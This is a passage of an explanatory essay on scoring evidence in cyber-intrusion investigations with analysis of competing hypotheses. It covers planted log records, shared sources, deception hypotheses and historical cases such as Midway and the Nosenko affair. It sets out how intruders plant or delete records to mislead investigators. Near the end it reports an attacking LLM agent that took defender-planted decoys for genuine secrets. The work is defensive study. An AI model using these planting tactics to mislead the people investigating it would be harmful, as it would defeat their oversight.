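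In the second transfer, a confirmed call-back leaves about a 4 percent probability of an intrusion, but it also rules out the 99 intruders who could not have faked it. Any remaining intruder is capable enough to fake the call-back and may do more damage. If the loss would be 10,000 hours of work instead of 1,000, the threshold for a full investigation falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, and the call-back no longer justifies closing the case.

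### Records that share a source

Several hard-to-forge records may all depend on one thing that the intruder controls. SolarWinds' customers could check that the Orion update came from the company's website and had a valid signature, and CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* notes that a legitimate SolarWinds installer put the malicious file in place. These three seemingly reassuring facts all came from the same company after the attackers had altered the program.

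Defenders' own tools can be such a shared source. In eight of the ten successful runs by Balassone and colleagues, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the program the defenders used to inspect and manage their machines, and sent commands through it. Once an intruder controls such a program, investigators can no longer treat its reports from different machines as independent. In all ten runs on the other network, the attackers failed to break in.

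Two records are weaker evidence when an intruder could forge both through one account. Suppose two records support the innocent explanation, and an intruder would fake each with a probability of 0.1. If the forgeries are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 and the highest combined likelihood ratio is 100. Suppose instead that one administrator account can alter both records, and there is a 5 percent chance that the intruder controls it and fakes both. The chance of both forgeries becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, and the highest ratio falls to 17.

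A third record that the same account can alter raises the limit only to just under 20, and more records of that kind can't raise it above 20. A third record that the account can't alter, with the same q of 0.1, raises the limit to about 170.

Investigators therefore need each record's provenance, meaning who entered the information, which program wrote it, where it has been stored, and who could have changed it. Someone who controls an account or machine may be able to falsify every record that depends on it. In the second transfer, the changed settings and the error message both depend on the database server. The backup program's maintainer is a more independent source and can say whether they changed the settings that evening.

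## Using contradictions to eliminate the true explanation

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ranks explanations by the evidence against them, so an intruder can gain more by contradicting the true explanation than by supporting a false one. If the false explanation is maintenance, for example, evidence that fits it does not improve its score, but a record that seems to rule out an intrusion counts against the true explanation. Investigators can therefore rank the true explanation below a false one even after listing it.

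### Why ACH relies on disproof

According to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, one item that contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it, but no amount of consistent evidence can prove it. Looking for contradictions therefore gives some protection against an intruder who only plants evidence for an innocent explanation.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Most intelligence hypotheses concern particular events, and one item of evidence rarely refutes them outright. Intrusion investigators also see log entries rather than the events themselves, so even a flat contradiction may come from a false entry.

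Suppose the other evidence favours an intrusion by 100 to 1, but one log entry seems to rule an intrusion out. An investigator who treats the entry as disproof gives it a likelihood of 0 under an intrusion, and no later evidence can raise the probability of an intrusion above 0. But if one intruder in 20 would forge such an entry, its likelihood under an intrusion is at least 0.05, and the odds are still at least 5 to 1 in favour of an intrusion.

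Investigators can therefore safely reject a hypothesis only when the contradictions are genuine, are independent of one another, and count against the hypothesis itself rather than just the way it was worded.

### A hypothesis worded too narrowly

In the 02:10 case, suppose the vendor's records trace the session to a computer in the vendor's office. If the investigators' hypothesis were "an intruder used the vendor's stolen password from somewhere else", this finding would contradict it. However, an intruder could also have taken over a computer in that office.

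Suppose that 70 percent of intruders with a vendor's access work from elsewhere and 30 percent work through one of the vendor's computers. Under the broader hypothesis, the finding has a likelihood of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. Under the maintenance hypothesis, it might be 0.9, because technicians sometimes work from home. The likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of maintenance, which is mild evidence. With the narrow wording, the investigators would have rejected the right explanation because one detail of it was wrong.

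An intruder can exploit this by falsifying only one detail that investigators expect. To guard against this, investigators can note which words of the hypothesis each piece of evidence contradicts and ask whether the explanation would still hold without them. They have to do the same for innocent explanations, but without defining "maintenance" so broadly that nothing can contradict it. Each variant they add needs a realistic share of the probability, like the 30 percent above.

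### Three planted records

The investigators now compare two explanations. They dropped the misconfigured backup and commodity malware, which had probabilities of about 1 percent or less once they knew that the vendor's session had started the copying. The intruder has planted three records on the database server that make the transfer look like a scheduled task. The last column gives invented likelihood ratios, which matter later.

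| Evidence | Source | Maintenance | Intrusion | Ratio in favour of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage address never used before | Network equipment | II | C | 25 |
| No change ticket | Ticket system | I | C | 4.5 |
| Vendor's sessions had never used the service account | Sign-in log | I | C | 3 |
| Session came from the vendor's office | Vendor's records | C | I | 1/3 |
| Record of a task at 02:10 | Database server | C | I | 1/6 |
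| Schedule entry from the week before | Database server | C | I | 1/6 |
| Message that the task finished | Database server | C | I | 1/6 |

Without the planted records, three items contradict maintenance and one contradicts an intrusion, so the intrusion ranks first. The planted records raise the number contradicting an intrusion to four, so maintenance ranks first even though the first four items haven't changed.

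Anyone with administrator rights on the database server could have written all three records. If the investigators count them as one item, the score is three against two and the intrusion ranks first again. They can do this without knowing that the records are false. A genuine task would also have produced all three together, so the second and third add little to the first.

The basic matrix has no place to note this. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests an optional scale for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item, but rating the items separately does not show that the same person could have faked several.

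People who use ACH seem to make this mistake. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The tendency became stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

### Counts, weights and likelihood ratios

The table compares three ways of scoring the same evidence. The weighted count again counts each II twice. The likelihood-ratio method uses prior odds of intruder to maintenance of 0.05 to 0.475, their values when the investigators first added the intruder hypothesis.

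| Scoring rule | Before planting | Three planted records | The three counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count, maintenance to intrusion | 3 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 2 |
| Weighted count, maintenance to intrusion | 4 to 1 | 4 to 4 | 4 to 2 |
| Likelihood ratios, probability of an intrusion | 92% | 5% | 66% |

Likelihood ratios use the most information, but here they produce the largest error when investigators wrongly assume the records are independent. The plain count puts maintenance narrowly ahead and the weighted count gives a tie, while the likelihood ratios make maintenance 95 percent likely. Each planted record divides the odds of an intrusion by 6, so three divide them by 216. The resulting 5 percent probability of an intrusion is just above the 4 percent threshold for a full investigation. A fourth planted record would reduce it to 0.9 percent and close the case.

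Counting the records as one item reduces the error, but the analyst still treats that item as unlikely in an intrusion. The ratio of 1/6 assumes that the records appear in 60 percent of genuine maintenance and, by coincidence, in 10 percent of intrusions. If three in ten intruders would plant them, the ratio for the whole set is about 0.6 and the probability of an intrusion is 88 percent.

Giving weak evidence less weight does not solve the problem either. If the investigators gave every record on the server half a point, the three planted records would add only 1.5 points, and intrusion would remain the leading explanation. But seven planted records would add 3.5 points and eliminate it. To prevent this, investigators have to limit the total points from each source as well as the weight of each item.

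Weighted counts also depend on who assigns the marks. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A and three items contradict hypothesis B more strongly, and differ only in how readily they give a double mark. All three give A a score of 5. The first gives B a 6 and so prefers A, the second gives B a 5 and has a tie, and the third gives B a 3 and prefers B. (The paper mistakenly reverses the first and third rankings.) An intruder who can produce many mild contradictions gains most from analysts who are reluctant to give double marks, because the few strong items against the innocent explanation then count for less.

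### Removing one source at a time

Heuer's sixth step is to test how much a conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, but removing items one at a time can miss planted evidence. Removing any one of the three planted records leaves the plain count tied. If the intruder had planted four, the maintenance explanation would still be ahead after investigators removed one. A better test is to remove all the evidence from one source and recalculate.

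| Source removed | Plain count, maintenance to intrusion | Probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 4 | 5% |
| Network equipment | 2 to 4 | 0.2% |
| Ticket system | 2 to 4 | 1% |
| Sign-in log | 2 to 4 | 2% |
| Vendor's records | 3 to 3 | 14% |
| Database server | 3 to 1 | 92% |

Almost all the evidence for maintenance comes from the database server. If there was an intrusion, this is the one machine the intruder is known to have used. The server's records may still be accurate, since genuine maintenance might also leave most of its traces there. The investigators can next check, for example, whether a copy of the schedule from the previous week contains the entry.

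The test works only if the investigators group the records correctly. If one administrator account can write to both the ticket system and the database server, they should remove the records from both together.

### When missing evidence counts against an intrusion

An intruder can also delete evidence so that the true explanation appears to be contradicted. An investigator who finds no trace of an intruder may mark the absence as inconsistent with an intrusion. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to notice such absences and ask why the evidence is missing. The event may not have happened, it may not normally leave visible traces, somebody may be hiding the traces, or nobody may have looked. Only the first of these reasons counts against the hypothesis.

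A missing trace contradicts an intrusion only if an intrusion would have left it and the attacker could not have removed it. Let t be the chance that an intrusion leaves the trace, r the chance that the intruder removes it, and s the chance that a search finds it if it is still there. The probability of finding nothing during an intrusion is then

1 − t × (1 − r) × s

We assume for simplicity that a search always finds nothing when the activity is innocent. When a search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of innocence is then 1 divided by the probability that the search would find nothing if the activity were malicious.

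| Missing trace | Left (t) | Removed (r) | Found if present (s) | Chance of finding nothing in an intrusion | Ratio in favour of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's commands in the server's own log | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| The same commands in a copy on a separate log server | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| A malicious file on the server | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.1 |

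A plain matrix could mark all three absences with the same I (inconsistent), although only the one on the log server deserves much weight, and even that is far from disproof. The clean malware scan does almost nothing to rule out an intruder with a valid password, who may never have needed a malicious file.

A log that lacks the expected entry is also different from a missing log. Suppose the server's log has an unexplained gap on 1 percent of ordinary nights and in 20 percent of intrusions. A gap is then 20 times as likely in an intrusion as on an ordinary night. An investigator who writes "no trace of an intruder in the log" when that hour is missing has counted evidence for an intrusion as evidence against one.

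### Trials with intelligence analysts

Whether ACH helps people reach the right answer is a separate question from whether its scoring rule is sound. The most detailed trial contributed to the work of SAS-114, a NATO research group on how analysts assess and communicate uncertainty. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports how the analysts worked, and a paper by Mandel and colleagues reports how accurate their probabilities were. Both papers cover the same 50 British analysts, so their results are not independent.

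The researchers trained 25 randomly chosen analysts in ACH for half a day and had them use it on a test problem. The other 25 used whatever method they liked and were trained afterwards. The problem was to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of 12 traits was in every tribe. Bayes' rule, with the traits treated as independent, gives a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, 31 percent for Dengo, 15 percent for Bango and 8 percent for Acanda.

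| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Used all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently to the evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

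Some rows have fewer analysts in the control group because the researchers could judge only those who had written down enough of their method. The groups are also small, so the effect on accuracy is very uncertain. The result in the first row is compatible with ACH raising the success rate by almost 30 percentage points or lowering it by 24.

The ACH group's probability estimates were off by an average of 0.26 and the control group's by 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 0.33. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the sums averaged 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the control group. ACH users were much better at judging which traits were useful, but this was barely related to their accuracy.

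Only 5 of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by contradictions alone, as their training required. Most also counted supporting evidence. The trial therefore tests ACH as trained analysts use it, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if they followed every step. Dhami and colleagues note that organisations depart from the procedure too. Analysts following a UK Ministry of Defence handbook score how likely each item of evidence is under each hypothesis, then add up all the scores, including those for evidence that fits.

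Following the disproof rule might not have helped with this problem. Suppose an analyst marks a contradiction whenever fewer than half of a tribe match the captured man on a trait. Conda, Bango and Acanda then have five contradictions each, and Dengo has seven. The right answer is tied with the two least likely tribes, and the second most likely tribe ranks last. If the analyst drops the two traits that count against every tribe and doubles the strongest remaining contradictions, Conda ranks first. The result therefore depends on choices each ACH user makes. Of the 25 users, 20 ended up with at least two tribes tied.

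The researchers also excluded deception by telling the analysts that the man had taken a truth serum and that all the information was accurate. Both papers argue that a method which fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That argument is reasonable for the scoring rule, but the trial could not test whether ACH helps analysts find hypotheses and evidence, because the researchers had supplied both.

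### Uncertain sources and other experiments

Karvetski and Mandel used less tidy evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, not selected for intelligence experience, and gave each participant six cases about a graffiti suspect who was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check, claims from two informants, and ratings of the informants' reliability. About half the participants were a control group with no set technique, and the rest completed an ACH matrix with weighted scores.

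These cases had no true answer, so the researchers measured whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. ACH brought no advantage on any of several measures, and its users gave weight to evidence that should have had none. An informant's claim that is as likely to be false as true does not help identify the suspect, but ACH users tended to count it in favour of whatever the informant had said. An intruder could benefit from the same habit, because a record that anyone could have written would still change the score.

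Replacing the counts with probabilities does not necessarily help people either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle correlated evidence. This fits the worked example, where the likelihood ratios strongly favored the wrong explanation because nobody had grouped the planted records.

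Other results are mixed, and many come from very small samples. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief) or the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. In a study of only 24 participants, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a January 2000 paper by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH.

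Averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues rescaled each analyst's probabilities to sum to 1 and averaged them across all 50 analysts, which reduced the error by 61 percent. Averaging groups of three gave much of that benefit. Averaging random answers also reduced their error, so the improvement did not come entirely from the analysts' combined knowledge. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers were real. Averaging would be less useful against planted evidence, because every analyst would read the same false records.

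### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of ACH value it for more than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review, compare and revise as events develop. Heuer thought the procedure had succeeded if it made analysts consider things they would otherwise have overlooked.

The NATO trial gives this some support, since ACH users were more likely to use all the evidence and far more likely to test their conclusions. But nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so the matrix did not reliably show how they had decided. A reviewer could at least see the mismatch and ask about it.

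There is less evidence that ACH makes people think of more explanations. Dhami and colleagues describe two papers by Kretz and others, covering 27 junior engineers. In these papers, ACH users did not consistently list more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. Some of the comparison group already knew ACH, which may have hidden a difference.

In intrusion investigations, the matrix would be more useful with a column for the source of each piece of evidence. A reviewer of the 02:10 case could then see at once that three of the four marks against an intrusion came from one server, and would know to check whether that server's records were false.

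None of these experiments tested language models. A program could apply the scoring rule to a model's marks the same way every time, which only one of the 25 ACH users managed. The model would still have to choose the marks and decide which records share a source, and its errors in doing so may differ from people's. Researchers could test for such errors by giving a model the same case with one, three or seven records from a single server, all supporting the same claim, and checking whether its verdict changes with the number of records.

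## Deception as a hypothesis of its own

Investigators may notice that most of the evidence for an innocent explanation comes from one server, but the basic matrix gives them no way to score what that might mean. They can add a deception hypothesis, which states that somebody planted some of the evidence to mislead them, and give it its own column beside the innocent explanations.

Only an intruder would plant the evidence, so this column is part of the intrusion hypothesis, and its probability has to be part of the probability of an intrusion. The investigators of the second transfer put the probability of an intrusion at 80 percent before they noticed the changed backup settings. If they think a quarter of intruders would plant evidence, they should split the 80 percent into 20 percent for an intrusion with planted evidence and 60 percent for one without.

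### Why deception succeeds

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* points out that a well-planned deception leaves little evidence to find, so analysts should keep deception as a hypothesis until something disproves it, or at least until a systematic search finds no evidence of it. Heuer's closing checklist, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, adds that deception will often be one of the hypotheses.

As with any missing trace, finding no sign of planted evidence is more informative when the search was likely to expose it. Suppose the probability of planted evidence is 20 percent and the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the probability to 9 percent if the search would expose 60 percent of planted evidence, but only to 19 percent if it would expose 5 percent.

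*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) explains why people are so easy to deceive. They form an impression early, when the evidence is still vague, and then fit later reports into it one at a time. No single report is enough to change their minds, and they rarely go back over all the reports together. Strengthening what people already believe is therefore much easier than changing it. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it controlled so that the Germans would trust its other controlled agents more. The Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

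Heuer supports this with Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where someone tried it, and in 79 percent of the cases it exploited what the victim already believed. Specific warnings were available in every case. The success rate probably overstates how often deception works in general, because deceptions that fail early may never be recorded. The finding about prior beliefs is more useful to intrusion investigators, because a team used to backup faults is easiest to mislead with another one.

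Exposing a deception may not undo its effects either. In one experiment Heuer describes, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received false feedback about how well they had done. They kept their impressions of their own ability even after the researchers told them the feedback was false. Investigators who discover a forged log entry should therefore reassess the whole case without it, because just crossing out its row may not change their view.

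### The deception checklist

Intelligence analysts have a standard checklist for deciding when to suspect deception. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits it to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, and lists its four parts. The table applies them to the second transfer, with invented answers.

| Part of the checklist | Question about the second transfer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
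| Motive, opportunity and means | Would an intruder gain if investigators blamed the backup, and could they change its settings? | Yes, with administrator rights on the server |
| Past opposition practices | Have intruders planted evidence here before? | No known case |
| Manipulability of sources | Who could have written the settings and the error message? | Any administrator of the server |
| Evaluation of evidence | Do records from elsewhere agree with them? | Nobody has checked |

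The first three answers help the investigators estimate how likely an intruder would be to plant this evidence, but they do not show that anybody did. Almost every intruder has a reason to look innocent, and every intruder with administrator rights has the means, so these answers would be much the same for most transfers from this server. "No known case" is also weak reassurance, because the company would not know about a deception that worked. Only the last question can distinguish a planted change from a genuine one, and the investigators have not yet answered it.

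Shaping Tomorrow, a forecasting website, warns that users of the checklist may see deception where there is none. For example, if 5 of 1,000 alerts involve planted evidence, and the checklist flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, it will flag about 104 alerts, of which only 4 or 5 involve planted evidence. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to check another record, not to accept the deception hypothesis.

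### Stech and Elsässer's process

In *Midway Revisited* (2004), Stech and Elsässer, the MITRE researchers who devised the krypton example, turned the search for deception into a procedure. They worried that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. A deceiver can produce evidence that people usually associate with an activity but that can also appear without it. For example, a country could release krypton to suggest it was enriching uranium.

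Their process first generates hypotheses, including plans that involve deception. If the adversary has a clear goal, a program works out courses of action that would achieve it. For broader questions, analysts supply a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, and the program adds "Other" to the list.

For each hypothesis, analysts then estimate how likely each item of evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Stech and Elsässer call this the most time-consuming step. Four hypotheses and 18 items would require 144 estimates, which is too many for a team with hundreds of alerts a day but may be practical for a few serious cases.

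The program puts the estimates into a Bayesian network with three layers: hypotheses, the events each would cause, and the evidence of those events. The middle layer is useful when evidence may be false, because it separates what happened from what somebody recorded. An intruder can copy a table without leaving a log entry, or create a log entry for a backup that never ran.

Next, the program calculates a likelihood ratio for every possible observation and sorts the observations by what a deceiver would want to do with them. Some strongly suggest the real plan, so the deceiver has to hide them, such as a record in the second transfer that the vendor's session started the copying. Others strongly suggest an innocent alternative, so the deceiver may fake them, as with the changed settings. Observations that are about equally likely either way are not worth collecting. The list also includes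 observations that would be informative if they were missing. Investigators can use the list to decide where to look before they know what they will find.

Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local from global deception. Local deception affects one source, and their definition includes innocent failures such as a broken sensor. Global deception is an adversary's coordinated effort across many sources. A single missing log entry may look the same in both cases, but coordinated deception should form a consistent pattern. If three separate systems each lose 1 percent of their entries at random, the chance that all three lose their entry for a given transfer is one in a million. But a full disk on a central log server could remove all three at once, so investigators should check whether entries about unrelated activity are missing too. A full disk would also affect those entries, but an intruder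 would have little reason to delete them.

To tell odd data from false data, R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in wartime intelligence, advised examining an anomaly through several kinds of source. He also advised comparing both its average and its variation with those of ordinary data, because fake data may have the right average but vary too little. Another of his recommendations was to run experiments that force an opponent to reveal something. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers knew that Japan was planning to attack a place it called "AF". To test whether this was Midway, the island's defenders sent an uncoded message saying that it was short of water, and Japanese messages soon reported that "AF" was short of water.

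Investigators of the second transfer could run such an experiment by copying the changed settings to an isolated machine and starting the backup. If the backup does not try to send the table to the same address, the settings cannot explain the transfer. If it does, the result is less informative, because a careful intruder would have made the settings work.

### The Midway reconstruction

Stech and Elsässer tested their process on the Battle of Midway from the Japanese point of view. The Japanese navy planned to seize the island and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. The Americans had pieced together over 90 percent of the plan. They used false radio traffic to suggest that their carriers were still in the South Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese fleet and sank four carriers.

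Japanese planners had thought of an ambush before the battle, so their hypotheses included the true one. According to Stech and Elsässer, the planners considered the possibilities one by one and never compared them all against all the evidence. The table shows the reconstruction's scores for three American responses. The counts come from matrices with 18 items of evidence, and the percentages come from the Bayesian network.

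| American response | Contradictions, standard ACH | Contradictions, deception version | Prior probability | Probability on 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, then sends carriers | 9 | 9 | 70% | under 2% |
| Surprised, does not respond | 6 | 8 | 20% | under 1% |
| Not surprised, carriers waiting | 7 | 7 | 9% | 98% |
| Other | not scored | not scored | 1% | under 1% |

The network raised the probability of an ambush from 9 to 98 percent, which takes evidence favouring it by about 500 to 1. The probability had already reached 70 percent by the end of May, a few days before the battle. One of the clearest signs of deception was that Japanese listeners kept hearing American carriers in the South Pacific, but nobody saw one there after 17 May. How much the lack of sightings should count depends on whether Japanese aircraft were searching the right waters.

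In the standard version of the matrix, the hypothesis that the Americans would not respond has the fewest contradictions, so Heuer's rule would have ranked a wrong hypothesis first. In the deception version, the ranking depends on what counts as evidence. The ambush leads by one contradiction, but that version includes a scout's report of American carriers on the morning of the battle. Without that report, the ambush and no response tie at seven contradictions each. Four other rows are Japanese estimates of the situation, and if they are removed too, the ambush leads again, with four contradictions to six.

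The gap between this weak lead and the network's 98 percent comes mostly from the probabilities that Stech and Elsässer entered. They call the priors "notional" and chose the other figures to represent what a deception analyst might have expected. They also knew how the battle ended, and people who know the outcome can easily judge the signs of an ambush to be stronger evidence than they would have seemed beforehand. Even small exaggerations multiply across many items.

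The reconstruction shows that a network can combine many weak signs into a strong conclusion, and that an analyst could have used it to argue for caution. It cannot show how often the process would raise a false alarm, because the Americans really were deceiving the Japanese. *Implementing Bayesian Statistics from an Analysis of Competing Hypothesis Framework*, a poster by Curnett from Purdue University, has the same limitation. It applies a similar method to the 1944 Allied invasion of France, and the probability of a landing in Normandy, where the Allies did land, rises from 20 percent under standard ACH to 85 percent. A fair test would mix cases with and without deception, use only evidence available at the time, and give the cases to analysts who do not recognise them.

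### A hypothesis that fits everything

The main objection to a deception hypothesis is that it can explain any evidence. An analyst can read innocent evidence as planted and suspicious evidence as the deceiver's mistake. Heuer himself calls the hypothesis almost immune to disconfirmation. In an ACH matrix, it could rank first without predicting anything, as could an entry for "none of these".

Likelihoods deal with this better than letters do, because a hypothesis that spreads its predictions over many outcomes gains little support from any one of them. Suppose a deceiver could choose among ten equally likely cover stories, and the investigators find evidence of one of them, maintenance. The deception hypothesis gives that story a probability of only 0.1. If genuine maintenance would have left this evidence with a probability of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1 in favour of maintenance.

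This refines the simplest assumption about planted evidence, that a deceiver always leaves the artifact the investigators found. In the earlier formula for planted evidence, q has to be the chance that an intruder plants this particular artifact. For the second transfer, q is one quarter, the share of intruders who would plant anything, multiplied by the share of those intruders who would choose the backup story.

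| Share of deceivers who choose the backup story | Ratio for the backup over deception | Probability of an intrusion, with or without planting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 18% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 32% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 57% |

Deceivers do not choose a cover story at random, though. If they exploit what their victims already believe, as most of the deceivers Whaley studied did, they will choose the explanation that investigators find most natural. The penalty is therefore large for an unusual cover story and small for a familiar one.

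Investigators can also drop the penalty by accident. After finding the changed settings, they might replace "an intruder planted evidence" with "an intruder planted evidence of a backup fault". The evidence has a probability close to 1 under the new hypothesis. But the backup fault was only one of ten stories, so the new hypothesis should have started with a tenth of the probability, or 2 percent instead of 20. If investigators keep the 20 percent, they exaggerate the case for deception tenfold.

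The same reasoning applies to innocent explanations. Suppose "something innocent" covers ten equally common causes, and one of them, a misconfigured backup, involves a change of settings 80 percent of the time. If the other nine coincide with such a change 2 percent of the time, the probability of a change under "something innocent" is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.1. That is no higher than under deception with ten cover stories. The 8 to 1 advantage therefore applies only to the backup explanation, not to innocent explanations as a group.

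### Making the hypothesis testable

A useful deception hypothesis states who planted which evidence, what access they used, and which independent record should contradict that evidence. "Somebody may have tampered with the logs" is too vague to test. For the second transfer, investigators could write, "An intruder used the vendor's account to change the backup settings that evening, so the separate log server should show the vendor's account signed in at that time."

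This version can fail. Suppose the intruder would probably have used the vendor's account but might have had another way in. Under the alternative, the backup program's maintainer made the change, and the vendor's account would be signed in only by coincidence.

| What the log server shows | If the intruder planted the change | If the maintainer made it | Ratio for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's account signed in | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 |
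| Vendor's account not signed in | 0.2 | 0.98 | about 1/5 |

If the two explanations started out equally likely, finding a sign-in would raise the probability of deception to 98 percent, and finding none would lower it to 17 percent. The investigators should write down both results before looking. Otherwise, if they find no sign-in, they may decide that the intruder altered the log server too. That is possible, but it is a separate and less likely hypothesis. If one intruder in 20 could alter the log server, the investigators should give this hypothesis about a twentieth of the original probability of deception and name another record that could contradict it.

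Porter, in *Toward practical cyber counter deception*, suggests another way to make the hypothesis more specific, which is to ask how large an organisation the deception would require. A deception that needs one administrator account is easier to believe than one that needs control of the database server, the log server and the maintainer's phone. Porter doubts the usual advice to look for incongruities, which rests on Whaley's rule that every deception creates the clues needed to expose it. He argues that a physical decoy is hard to make perfect, but attackers on a network have few such limits. His argument is too strong as a general rule, since a mismatch inside the program exposed the copied header in Olympic Destroyer. But it is a good reason to look for disagreement in records the intruder could not reach, because those under the intruder's control may agree perfectly.

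Someone also has to argue for the deception hypothesis. Heuer thinks one analyst can't be expected to make the strongest case both for and against deception on a very complex question. He proposes a separate counter-deception staff for such cases, but warns against making it an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. A security team could similarly have one analyst write the deception hypothesis and another choose the records to test it.

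### When investigators distrust genuine evidence

Warning people about deception can make them reject the truth. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans reached the enemy before a military attack. The victims accepted all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they judged one case in ten correctly, which is worse than chance. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but Heuer offers a convincing explanation for the pattern. Alert analysts become more sceptical of all the evidence, so they rely more on what they already believe and dismiss whatever does not fit. They may therefore accept a good fake that fits their beliefs and reject a genuine plan that does not.

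The CIA had this problem in the 1960s. James Angleton, who led its counterintelligence staff, believed that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was running a vast deception against the West. *The Monster Plot* (2011), an article in the agency's journal, describes how a KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, reinforced this belief. Some officers treated a later defector, Yuri Nosenko, as part of the deception.

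The CIA (2019) has since released part of an internal study of the episode, written in 1976 or later. According to the study, Nosenko suggested two Soviet diplomats whom the agency might recruit, and other sources had independently confirmed that the two men might be open to an approach. Normally this would have supported Nosenko, but the officers took it as a further sign that the KGB was offering them the men. The study concludes that once every source might be part of the plot, no independent sources were left.

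The officers' reasoning broke a basic rule of probability. If confirmation from another source favours deception, a lack of confirmation must favour honesty. Suppose 90 percent of planted defectors and 60 percent of genuine ones would receive such confirmation. Finding it favours deception by 1.5 to 1, and not finding it favours honesty by 4 to 1. An investigator who would have become more suspicious either way is not using the evidence. To guard against this, investigators can ask, before checking a record, which result would make deception less likely.

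Senior officers told the study's researchers that the theory set the agency's work back by years. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the researchers had no time to examine it in depth and concentrated on a few cases. Their criticism of the method is better supported. They report that Angleton's staff, while he led it, never wrote down a complete, documented account of the supposed threat, so nobody could analyse it systematically. Heuer's counter-deception staff would face the same danger if it didn't share its reasoning.

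An attacker can exploit this suspicion. Stech and Elsässer use the term "double play" for a tactic in which a deceiver lets true evidence appear but makes it look suspicious, so that the victim rejects it. On a network, an intruder might want investigators to find one obvious forgery so that they stop trusting genuine records too.

In the 02:10 case, the probability of an intrusion was 92 percent based on the four genuine records used in the comparison with maintenance. The strongest evidence for an intrusion was the network equipment's record of an unfamiliar storage address. If the investigators discarded that record because they had found a forgery nearby, the probability would fall to 32 percent.

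Partial doubt does much less damage. That record has a likelihood of 0.5 under an intrusion and 0.02 under maintenance, a ratio of 25. Suppose the investigators allow a 5 percent chance that the record is false and would have appeared under either hypothesis. Its likelihoods become 0.525 and 0.069, the ratio falls to 7.6, and the probability of an intrusion is still 78 percent. People find it difficult to doubt evidence only partially. Heuer cites research in which people either accepted an uncertain report as fully reliable or ignored it, and the CIA study found that the officers in the Nosenko case rarely considered a middle ground between trustworthy and hostile.

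Repeated false alarms can have a similar effect. Heuer describes how a deceiver might provoke several warnings of an attack that never comes, so that the victim takes the next warning less seriously. A security team that has just investigated five supposed deceptions and found five backup faults faces the same risk. It can protect itself by recording why each alarm was false, because five faults in one backup program are little evidence that an alarm from the vendor's account is false too.

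### Tests with language models

A model investigating an intrusion could fail by accepting a cover story or by calling genuine records fake. Two recent papers test related abilities, but neither tests models on intrusion investigations.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which defenders plant false information to mislead an attacking agent called ARTEX. In 30 of 110 valid runs (27 percent), the agent reported planted secrets as genuine. In five of those 30, its report also labelled another item a decoy, so recognising one fake did not always lead the agent to identify the others. An attacking agent has a different task from an investigator, so this rate does not apply to alert triage.

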